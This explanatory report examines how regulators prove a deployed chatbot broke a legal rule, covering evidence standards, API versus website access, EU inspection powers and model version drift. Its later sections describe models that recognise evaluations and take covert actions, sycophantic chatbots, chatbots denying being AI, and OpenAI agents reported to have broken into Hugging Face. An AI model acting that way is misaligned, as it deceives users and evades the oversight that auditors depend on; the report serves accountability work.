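# Proving that a deployed AI model broke a legal requirement

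## What has to be proved, and how convincingly

Regulators, prosecutors and courts have begun only in the last few years to face the problem of proving that a deployed AI model broke a legal requirement. When a public body with the power to enforce a law (an *authority*) suspects that an AI system in everyday use is breaking that law, it must show which system produced an output and that the output, or the company's conduct, breached a rule. Other people must be able to check the authority's evidence.

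Some of the laws are new, such as the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Other laws are much older than the technology, such as Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, under which the state sued the developer of the chatbot service Character.AI in May 2026.

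### How a deployed system produces an output

Most chatbots run on a language model, which is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that the company sets by training the model on text. When someone sends a *prompt*, the model computes a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. Software picks one fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If the model gives "Yes" a 97% probability and "No" a 3% probability as the first word of its answer to "Are you an AI?", about three answers in a hundred will start with "No", even though nothing in the system has changed between them.

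The public uses a *deployed system*, which is the model together with everything the company has put around it. The company that supplies the system, its *provider*, usually places hidden instructions ahead of the user's words, such as a name and a personality to adopt. It may also connect the model to tools like a search engine and run filters that block text on the way in or out. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act in July, lists such layers: refusal training (which alters the weights themselves), guardrails on prompts, classifiers and filters for content, usage restrictions, and abuse detection. A forbidden output has passed through all the layers the provider installed, and changing any one of them can make the output stop or start.

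Courts are used to evidence that doesn't change. In May 2006 Commission officials inspecting the energy company E.ON Energie in Munich locked some documents in a room overnight and put a plastic seal across the door. By morning the seal had shifted by about two millimetres and the word VOID showed all over it. The company denied having broken it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *E.ON Energie AG v European Commission* (2012) recounts the dispute that followed, which was about how the seal behaved. The manufacturer explained how the seal worked, and both an institute consulted by E.ON and a sworn expert appointed by the Commission examined it. The institute tested the effects of shearing, ageing, humidity and a cleaning product. The Court upheld the €38 million fine.

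Nobody outside the provider can examine the complete system behind a live chatbot. The weights are on the provider's servers, and a copy of them without the hidden instructions and filters would be a different system from the one the public used. The provider may also have replaced that system by the time an expert arrives. An authority can usually obtain a record of an exchange, plus whatever it can make the company hand over.

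### A chatbot that sometimes denies being an AI

In a hypothetical case, a rule requires a chatbot to say that it is an AI whenever a person sincerely asks. A company's companion chatbot, which has a human first name, usually complies but sometimes says that it is a person.

Existing laws come close to this. Utah's code, as amended by the Utah Legislature (2026), requires a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer to disclose this if the consumer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out. A neighbouring provision, *Utah Code Ann. § 13-77-104* (2026), protects anyone from enforcement if their system conspicuously discloses that it is AI at the outset and throughout the interaction. The European Commission reads the AI Act as requiring providers to design their systems to disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks, and also when a person seems likely to be confused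 about it.

The word "sincerely" in the invented rule is meant to exclude users who ask the question in character during a role-play they set up. But an investigator who asks the question already knows the answer, so on a literal reading no official test could catch a breach. A more sensible reading judges sincerity by how the question appears within the conversation. Utah's wording produces this result directly because it depends on the clarity of the request, not the user's state of mind.

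### Four kinds of requirement

What would prove a breach depends heavily on how the legislature drafted the rule.

Some rules forbid an output, and one instance may be enough to prove a breach. The Pennsylvania case rests on such a rule. According to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026), a state investigator opened an account, found a character called "Emilie" described as a doctor of psychiatry, and wrote that he felt sad, empty and unmotivated. The state alleges that the chatbot offered to schedule a mental health assessment, told him it could prescribe medication and supplied an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. If the state proves that the exchange took place and that the chatbot's statements amount to what the Medical Practice Act forbids, it has proved a breach. The Shapiro Administration, the governor's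 side in the case, says the service has more than 20 million users a month, which bears on how urgently a court should intervene but not on whether the breach occurred.

Rules about a rate, or about a gap between groups, need different evidence, because a single output proves almost nothing about either. In 1978, American federal agencies adopted a numerical threshold for hiring in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. They would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a screening tool passes 48 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold. But a tool that treated both groups identically would still produce a gap of at least twelve points, in one direction or the other, in about one in ten samples of this size. With a thousand people in each group and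 the same percentages, chance is no longer a serious explanation. The authority therefore needs a sample and a calculation rather than a striking example. In recital 9 of the European Union's amending regulation, lawmakers mention biased scoring tools that keep groups from public services, but they set no threshold there, so an authority would have to argue from discrimination law in general.

A third sort of rule concerns what the company did. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", to assess and mitigate that risk. A bad output is only indirect evidence of a breach, because a model can produce one even after a careful assessment. A company that assessed nothing is in breach even if no harm has happened yet. The authority needs to know what tests the staff ran, what they learned and when, and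 what they then decided, and much of that evidence is inside the company.

Finally, some duties are to keep documents and to make true statements, and the proof of a breach lies in the paperwork. Article 11 of the AI Act, as the European Union amended it in 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and lets authorities assess it. These duties start to apply only in December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Providers of general-purpose models already face fines if they give the EU's AI Office incomplete or misleading information, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If a required document is missing, its absence proves the breach. Proving a statement false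 takes evidence of both what the provider said and what is true, and testing can supply the latter. If the companion app's provider has assured the authority in writing that its chatbot always discloses, one authentic denial shows that the assurance is wrong, though not that anyone at the company knew it.

Real provisions often mix these. The EU AI Act's new ban on systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent is one example. Unless such images are the system's intended purpose, the ban applies to a provider only if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and if reasonable and adequate safeguards are absent. In those cases, one image is not enough to prove a breach. The authority also has to show that the result is reproducible and argue about whether the safeguards are adequate.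 Under recital 12, they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

The two real disclosure rules differ in the same way. Utah requires a business to disclose its use of AI when asked, so, read literally, the rule is breached by a single failure to do so. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design and develop the system so that people are informed they are talking to an AI. A provider whose system denied being an AI once could argue that the design was sound. The authority could cite the European Commission's view that people must be "effectively and consistently informed" for as long as the system is in use. That view is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

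### The elements of a breach

Under any of these rules, the authority has to link a system, its provider, a date, a place, an output or conduct, and the rule. Proof of any one of these can fail even if the others are established.

Identifying the *system* decides, among other things, who may bring the case. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the basic division, in which national authorities enforce the rules on AI systems and the Commission alone enforces those on general-purpose models. Cuatrecasas reports that the July amendments gave the AI Office exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. The case therefore belongs to the AI Office if the companion app runs on its provider's own general-purpose model, but probably to a national authority if the provider rents the model from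 someone else.

Renting also makes it harder to identify the *provider*. The denial might come from the rented model's training or from the app company's hidden instructions. Article 50 places the duty on whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, and the European Commission places suppliers of bare models outside that article, so the source of the denial matters less than it might seem. A company that modifies another's system, such as by training it on new data, and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system, while the original provider stays responsible for the original. An authority that cannot tell the two systems apart may charge the wrong company.

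The date can decide a case by itself. The ban on non-consensual intimate images became applicable on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. An image from November does not breach that ban, though it may help to show what the system could do a week later if nothing changed in between. Sometimes the date of a change must also be proved, because high-risk systems already on the market when their rules begin to apply have a grace period that, according to Cuatrecasas, lasts only while the design stays the same.

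On *place*, the EU's rules apply to providers anywhere in the world if people use the system's output in the Union. The European Commission adds that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not be enough on its own to bind a foreign provider that never offered its system there. An investigator in Lisbon can show that the service is open to people in the EU by signing up through the ordinary website, but getting in by bypassing a regional block shows little.

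The authority must also prove what the AI said or did, and that this broke the rule. In the companion app case, it must show that the question was sincere, so it needs the whole conversation and not just the last two lines. Under the real Article 50(1), an exception would also matter, because there is no duty to inform people that they are interacting with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The authority must also show that the company is liable for what the AI said. The Utah Legislature addressed this expressly by providing that a business cannot use the fact that the AI made the statement as a defense.

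### How convincing the proof must be

The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the facts stay unclear. This is normally the authority, though the task of producing evidence can move to the company during a case. The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence has to be.

Common-law countries express the standard of proof as a degree of probability. In most civil cases it is the balance of probabilities. The English judge Alfred Denning explained in *Miller v Minister of Pensions* (1947) that a party meets its burden of proof if the tribunal thinks its case more probable than not, and fails if the probabilities are equal. For crimes, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and the US Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the Constitution requires this for every fact that makes up the offence. Fines that a regulator imposes on a company are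 harder to classify. *Neglected nexus between competition law and human rights* reports that Hong Kong's courts, unlike those in other common-law systems, have required proof beyond reasonable doubt for financial penalties in competition law, on human rights grounds. It also warns that this standard is hard to apply to complex economic evidence. The same difficulty could well arise with statistical evidence about a model.

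EU courts mostly avoid probabilities. *The Standard and the Burden of Proof in Competition Law Cases* (2024), a note from the European Union to the OECD, describes what the Commission must produce when it fines a company for breaking competition law. It needs "sufficiently serious, precise and consistent evidence" that, taken as a whole, firmly convinces the court that the infringement took place. In *E.ON Energie*, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the Commission must prove the infringement and that any remaining doubt must benefit the company, because the presumption of innocence covers proceedings that can end in a fine. Yet the lower court in the same case had rejected E.ON's argument that the Commission must prove beyond any reasonable doubt that the company was responsible for the state of the seal at issue. The EU note acknowledges that the lack of a clear threshold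 creates uncertainty, and *Unravelling the Presumption of Innocence in EU Competition Enforcement* argues that the outcome comes to depend on the judge's personal beliefs.

The Commission has less to prove in merger cases, where it forecasts what a merger will do to a market. Because forecasts are uncertain, the Court requires only that the predicted effect be more likely than not. AI law raises questions about the past, such as whether a chatbot denied being an AI on 3 October, and questions that are largely forecasts, such as whether a model poses a systemic risk. The courts may therefore require less proof for an order to reduce a risk than for a fine for a past breach. This is an inference from competition law. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according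 to Christoph. But the presumption of innocence is a general principle of EU law, so it should presumably protect an AI company as well as it protects a company accused of joining a cartel.

The standard of proof is separate from how often the system misbehaves, though the two are easily confused. Suppose the companion app denies being an AI in 2% of conversations. If a single denial breaches the rule, the authority must prove that one denial happened, and it can be nearly certain of that. If the rule allows denials in up to 1% of conversations, the authority must prove that the true rate is above 1%, which is a claim about all conversations, including those it did not see. EU competition judgments contain a similar confusion. According to the European Union's note, they describe effects as "capable", "likely" or "probable" in ways that mix up what the Commission must prove with how firmly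 it must prove it.

A case may also be weak overall even when the evidence for each element is fairly good, because doubts accumulate. If an authority is 90% sure of each of the six elements, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six hold is about 53% (0.9⁶). That is just above the balance of probabilities and far below the criminal standard. Common-law courts usually consider each element separately, without doing this multiplication. In practice, the doubts are rarely independent, since one reliable server record can establish the system, the date and the words.

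The proof required also depends on the remedy. Pennsylvania has asked for a preliminary injunction, an interim order that a court can grant before the case is finally proved. A transcript that is enough for such an order might not be enough for a fine, and might fall well short of what a conviction requires.

### Whether the evidence gets in, and what it counts for

*Admissibility* is whether a court may consider a piece of evidence at all, and *weight* is how much the evidence counts once it is admitted. A court might exclude a transcript that an authority obtained by breaking into the provider's servers. Most courts would admit a cropped screenshot but might give it less weight because part of the image is missing.

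American federal courts set a low threshold for authenticity. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item must produce enough to support a finding that it is what the party claims, and the jury or judge then decides how far to believe it. In EU competition cases, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *E.ON Energie* that only the General Court may assess the value of evidence the Commission obtained properly, provided the General Court follows the rules on the burden of proof and the taking of evidence. The Court of Justice will intervene on appeal only if the General Court has distorted the clear sense of the evidence. So a company or authority that loses the argument about the weight of the evidence at first instance will seldom get a second chance.

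The E.ON seal case shows that flawed evidence can still be admitted. The seal was past its shelf life, E.ON had refused to sign the report of the breach, and the only photographs were taken on a mobile phone in the afternoon, after an inspector had opened the door and pulled part of the seal loose. The evidence was admitted anyway, and the General Court found that none of these problems invalidated the written report or the matching statements of the inspectors who had seen the seal that morning. A screenshot of the companion app's denial would probably be admitted on similar terms. Its weight would depend on whether someone recorded the whole conversation at the time, whether a second person saw it, and whether anything ties the words on the screen to the system the company was running that day.

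## How investigators get access to the model

Anyone with an email address can open an account on the companion app and ask it whether it is an AI. If it denies being one, finding out which layer of the system produced the denial usually takes access that only the provider can give. Investigators with that access can explain the denial better, but what they find can be weaker evidence of what the public got, because the provider knows about the investigation and has some control over what they see.

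### An ordinary user account

An investigator with an ordinary account uses the deployed system as the public does, with the provider's hidden instructions and filters in place. If the system denies being an AI, the denial comes from the real product, so the investigator doesn't have to show that the test resembled it.

The exchange doesn't show which version of the model answered, or whether the denial came from the model's training or from the hidden instructions. It also may not show what other users get. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used the same subscription for all their accounts with each provider, turned off memory and personalisation, and opened a fresh browser session for every question. They still couldn't rule out that a provider was sending some requests to a different variant of the model.

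Sending a model many questions is difficult in practice. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions in any three hours, partly to avoid triggering the sites' bot defences, and they warn that terms of service may forbid automated use. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, tried to automate their questions to ChatGPT and Gemini but failed, so they entered them all by hand.

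The provider of an online service can see an account's email address, payment details, network address and every message, so it can probably recognize an investigator who signs up from a government network. EU Regulation 2019/1020, which the AI Act extends to AI systems, allows national market surveillance authorities to acquire product samples under a cover identity, although legislators wrote that rule mainly with physical goods in mind.

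### The public API

An *API* (application programming interface) lets software send requests to a model without a person typing them. An authority can use it to ask the same question ten thousand times overnight, change one word at a time, and keep an exact copy of each reply. It can also write the hidden instructions that an app company would normally give the model, and test whether the model will deny being an AI when told to play a human. The provider can see these requests and knows whose account they come from. It can change the model while keeping the same name, or treat one customer's requests differently.

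The API's main weakness in a case about a consumer app is that it usually lacks the layers the provider adds to its own product. Wang and colleagues tested seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families by sending identical questions from nine test sets to the API and the chat website within seconds of each other. The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The largest gap, 28.4 points, was for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of whether a chatbot sides with whichever party to a quarrel is telling the story. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but worse on the website, so an authority using the API to compare the two products for discrimination would have reached the wrong conclusion about which was worse.

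Wang and colleagues tried to make the API imitate the website by adding publicly circulating versions of the providers' hidden instructions. For the five systems where they had such a text, the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning didn't reliably help either. They could not confirm that the website and the API ran the same model, so some of the gap may come from a difference between models. Whatever the cause, the API result doesn't describe the product an authority is investigating.

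An authority can't simply correct for the gap either, because its direction varies. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, collected 57,000 responses from four chatbots and found that the consumer versions were generally more flattering than the APIs. But DeepSeek told both sides of the same quarrel they were right 43% of the time on its website and 82.3% of the time through its API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues held 20-turn conversations on delusional and conspiratorial themes with two OpenAI models. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. In its documentation, OpenAI had presented those API versions as the ones to use for studying the website's behavior.

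A model's API and web versions can also diverge after an authority has checked that they agree, so the authority will have to repeat the check. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how chatbots rate a pseudo-scientific claim, found that in November 2025 a version of Grok gave the claim about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. In another round, the scores for a single Grok identifier stayed at 75 through the API but swung between zero and partial credit on the web.

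Lipphardt and colleagues found that the websites of ChatGPT and Gemini withheld or toned down content more often than the APIs did. One automated grader found this in 18% of website answers for both, compared with 13% of API answers for ChatGPT and 9% for Gemini. Their evidence is weaker because a second automated grader agreed with the human graders on only 14% of the ChatGPT comparisons, and because the researchers hid one instruction from the user's view when using the API but pasted it into the user's message on the website.

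### An API with extra outputs

Some APIs return the probabilities behind an answer as well as its text. If the model gives "No" a 3% probability as the first word of its reply to "Are you an AI?", an investigator who sees only text needs more than a thousand calls to estimate that figure to within a percentage point. An investigator who sees the probabilities can read it from a single call, although it varies slightly between calls. The figure covers only the first word, and the app may deny being an AI later in the reply or in other words. Under a rule that forbids denials, the authority still needs a denial that somebody received, because a probability isn't an output.

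These numbers are also very sensitive to changes in the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent models the letter "x" and compared the probabilities for the first fragment of the reply. In trials on models they had altered themselves, this method could detect a single step of additional training. An hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

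The provider decides whether to supply the model's output probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the model connections they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned them. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini returned usable probabilities, while the other closed services tested either rejected the request or returned nothing usable.

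An API can also provide information that helps to explain an answer. ChatGPT's API lists the pages its web search returned as well as those it cited, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations. An authority could use this list to check whether a false claim about a product came from a web page or from the model. However, the audit found that ChatGPT favoured manufacturers' pages through the API and reviews on ChatGPT's website, so the explanation may not apply to what consumers saw.

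### Internal access, weights and servers

A provider's own staff can usually run the model with its filters off. An authority with the same access can distinguish what the model does from what the filters do. Suppose the companion app's model denies being an AI in 10% of test conversations without the filters and in 2% with them. The filters then catch most denials but not all, which would matter under a rule that depends on whether the safeguards are adequate, like the EU's ban on non-consensual intimate images. The 10% doesn't prove a breach, because the public never received the denials that the filters stopped. The provider also builds this test environment and can normally watch everything that happens in it, so the investigator needs other evidence that the model being tested is the one the public uses.

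With a copy of the weights and source code, an authority can run the model on its own computers, where the provider can't watch the tests or change the model halfway through. It can examine the model's internal activity, and it may find things in the code that questioning the model would probably miss, such as a rule that treats certain accounts differently. But the provider chooses which files to hand over. If it leaves out the app's hidden instructions, the copy may never deny being an AI even though the app does.

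The servers that run the live service hold the current hidden instructions, the filters, the rules that decide which users get which version, and the logs. An investigator who can inspect them while a colleague sends a question from an ordinary account can follow the question through every layer of the system. No other kind of access ties an output so firmly to a system. This works best for current behavior. To investigate a past output, such as a denial last October, the authority depends on what the provider kept. Company engineers will usually operate the servers during the inspection, and they could change the configuration before the inspectors arrive, although a well-run company's deployment records should show the change.

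### The argument over black-box access

Auditors call it *black-box* access when they can only send inputs and read outputs, and *white-box* access when they can also examine and alter the model's inner workings. In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models were almost all black-box. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this was too little. Testing can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because a model can receive too many different inputs to try them all. Black-box testers can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, auditors can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, or train it a little further to see whether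 a suppressed ability comes back. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, training data and the results of the company's own tests, which they called *outside-the-box* access.

Developers worry about leaks. Casper and colleagues responded that auditors could use specially built APIs that never release the weights, or work in secure rooms on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. They added that auditors could be bound by confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors.

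The case for access to a model's weights is stronger for certifying that a system is safe than for proving that it broke a rule. An authority with an authentic record of one denial doesn't need the weights to show that the denial happened. It may need them if the law requires the provider to have adequate safeguards.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and examines when an audit needs more. One benefit it gives for black-box access is that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. The later comparisons of APIs with websites show that this is true only if the auditor tests the deployed product itself.

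Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much access it had to the model's internals. Extra queries and a larger auditor reduced the error in estimating the gap between how a model treats two groups much more than deeper access did. An authority investigating discrimination should probably negotiate for more queries before it asks for the model's weights.

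Deeper access mattered more when the provider was cheating. In a second task, a dishonest provider answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors by how often they would rank a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. On this measure, called *AUROC*, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect auditor scores 1. Auditors who saw only the model's decisions scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Scores rose as auditors saw more of the model's inner workings. The models in these two tasks were simple classifiers with five inputs, so we can't infer much about chatbots from the exact figures.

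The third task, detecting lies, did use large language models. With the deepest access and the most data, the auditors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. Investigators with access to a model's internals therefore still need evidence of what the model did.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that outside auditors mostly get whatever access the company chooses to give. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation. It covered seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*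 (2026) proposes three standard levels of access, from black-box with minimal information to white-box with comprehensive information. An evaluator without legal powers would still have to persuade the company to grant any of them.

### The European Union's procedure

The European Commission has investigative powers over providers of general-purpose models, and it normally starts by requesting documents. Under the rules on its *Article 91* page, it can request the documentation that the AI Act requires providers to keep, plus any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A company's lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains responsible if it is wrong, incomplete or misleading.

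If that isn't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for doing so. The first is to assess compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so in an ordinary compliance case the AI Office must request information first. The second is to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, and the text doesn't require a failed information request for this. In both cases the AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. Before demanding access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's internal tests and safeguards. This can save time, but the provider also learns what the AI Office is interested in.

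*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the practical details. Under its Article 2, a decision demanding access must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline, and it may set minimum speeds. Access may extend to the source code, the weights, the hosting infrastructure and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system during a conversation, and may include every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. An API that allowed only ten questions an hour would presumably breach this requirement if the evaluation needed thousands.

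The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that could track the evaluation, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the work. This prevents the provider from studying the test questions and preparing the model for them, but it also leaves the provider without a record that could confirm the results. The provider will later be able to see the case file and challenge it, so the Commission has to keep a very complete record itself.

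Under Articles 3 and 4, the Commission selects outside experts through an open call or a procurement procedure, or appoints members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts the expert had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, giving reasons. The field is small, so some of the best-qualified people will have recently worked for one of the companies.

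The Commission can use these powers before formally opening proceedings. A request for documents or access also restarts the five-year limitation period for a fine, according to the text of the regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). A provider that intentionally or negligently refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's main rules. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusals, 1% of turnover, but the European Commission's *Article 101* page lists refusals under the 3% maximum.

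No company is known to have gone through an Article 92 evaluation yet, and Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small. If a company rents its model, as the companion app's company might, an evaluation of that model doesn't cover the company's own hidden instructions, so a national authority would have to get those.

### American and British powers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, can issue a *civil investigative demand* for documents, physical items, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC can also order companies to file special reports. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions, including the developer of Character.AI. The FTC's statute has no list of access levels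 like the EU's, so an FTC lawyer who wanted to run tests inside a company's systems would have to rely on its general wording or the company's consent.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has run its own tests on the social network X and its chatbot Grok, and has a power closer to the EU's. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can require a company to perform a test or demonstration and let Ofcom's staff watch remotely in real time. It can also have a skilled person report on the company at the company's expense. As passed, though, the Act covers a chatbot only in some cases, such as when users can share its output with one another or when it searches the web. A companion app that only talks to one person at a time could fall outside it. A demonstration by the company's own staff also shows only how the system behaves when the company knows the regulator is watching.

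### Systems that behave differently under inspection

The Volkswagen emissions case is a precedent for testing a product in ordinary use. American regulators approved diesel cars based on laboratory tests with a fixed driving pattern, and Volkswagen's cars passed. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in the boot of a Jetta and a Passat and drove them on ordinary roads. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models. Software in the cars detected tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully turned on the emission controls only during those tests.

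The researchers found the discrepancy without seeing the software, by measuring the same cars in a setting that the company hadn't prepared for. This approach can also avoid the poor result that Goyal and colleagues got from outputs alone, since their simulated auditors saw only the answers that the provider chose to report.

An AI provider could make a model behave differently when it is tested, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars, but a model may also do this without anyone having intended it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The newest model in each closed-source family did best, so models released since then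 are probably better still. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of six models also differed between test prompts and real ones.

None of this shows that models act on the difference. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can answer the question may never raise it unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments with mixed results. In one, adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. In another, which used openly available reasoning models, the same kind of change had at most a small effect. Evaluators still take the possibility seriously. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to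 recognise that it was being evaluated.

For an authority, the risk is greater when a test finds nothing. If the companion app denies being an AI during an inspection, the denial still happened, but a thousand inspected conversations without a denial may only show how the app behaves under inspection. The opposite error is also possible. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly if it treats a scene as a simulation without consequences. A provider could use that argument against a test built on an elaborate invented scenario, but less easily against a short, natural question from an ordinary account.

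### Testing without warning, and comparing the results

An authority should run its first tests from ordinary accounts before it sends the provider any letter, because the provider may then change the system to hide the problem or to fix it. The authority can spread the accounts over several devices, places and subscription types, and have people ask the question the way users do.

Investigators can put the same questions through each kind of access they obtain, as close together in time as possible, and keep using ordinary accounts throughout. Suppose ordinary accounts produce 20 denials in 1,000 conversations and the provider's inspection environment produces none in 1,000. If both had the same underlying rate and the conversations were independent, all 20 denials would fall on one side only about twice in a million times. The provider may have an innocent explanation, such as a filter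 or update applied to only one of the two. If the provider supplies a general-purpose model, the Commission can ask for that explanation under Article 91.

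## Showing which version of the model answered

Suppose an investigator records 30 denials in 1,000 conversations with the companion app in September and 5 in 1,000 in October. Combining the two months gives a rate of 1.75%. But if the provider changed the app at the end of September, no version of it had that rate. Under a rule that allows denials in up to 1% of conversations, the authority would have a good case for September but probably none for October.

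The version matters less under a rule that forbids any denial, because the provider is responsible for whatever the app told its users. The authority may still have to link the output to something else, such as an internal test report, the supplier of a rented model, or a grace period that lasts only while the design stays the same.

### What can change behind the same name

The weights change whenever the provider trains the model further, perhaps to block a newly discovered way around its safeguards. The provider can also store the same weights less precisely, for example with 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 16. This process, called *quantization*, makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers.

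Hidden instructions can change without any training. According to Chauvin and colleagues, people using the chatbot Grok on X were given a version with altered hidden instructions three times in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these changes and a bad update for the third. Filters can also change separately. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter.

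A provider may also change its default settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers, or how randomly the software picks each fragment of text (the *temperature*). Sometimes the change is an accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that stopped it from picking the most likely fragments. Nobody detected the bug for weeks, and some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

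Finally, the provider can route a request to a different model. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash. A provider could also switch to a smaller model when its servers are busy, or only for some kinds of question.

### What a user can observe

Someone using a chat website sees the product's name and sometimes a menu of models, and can notice the changes above only through the answers. For API users, the response can also include a field naming the model that answered. Facchini stored this field for every call in 2026, and it always matched the model requested. The match is weak evidence of which version answered, because the provider fills in the field and doesn't have to update it when a filter or setting changes. In Facchini's audit, the results for one of Anthropic's models shifted markedly within five weeks while the field stayed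 the same.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models questions like "Who are you?" hundreds of times. At best, the models gave their family name and developer, and they answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or precision correctly. When the researchers added a hidden instruction that the model was Meta's LLaMA, models from other companies often identified themselves as LLaMA. A companion app's answers about its version are even less reliable if it has instructions to play a human.

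Some model names are *aliases*, which the provider points at newer models over time, while a *snapshot* name is supposed to refer to one fixed version. Of the six companies whose documents Facchini examined, four use aliases and four offer snapshots. Mistral warns that people who use aliases can be affected by changes without notice. Only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind a snapshot will stay the same, and its promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output. An authority that can choose should test a snapshot, although the name shows only which version the provider meant to serve.

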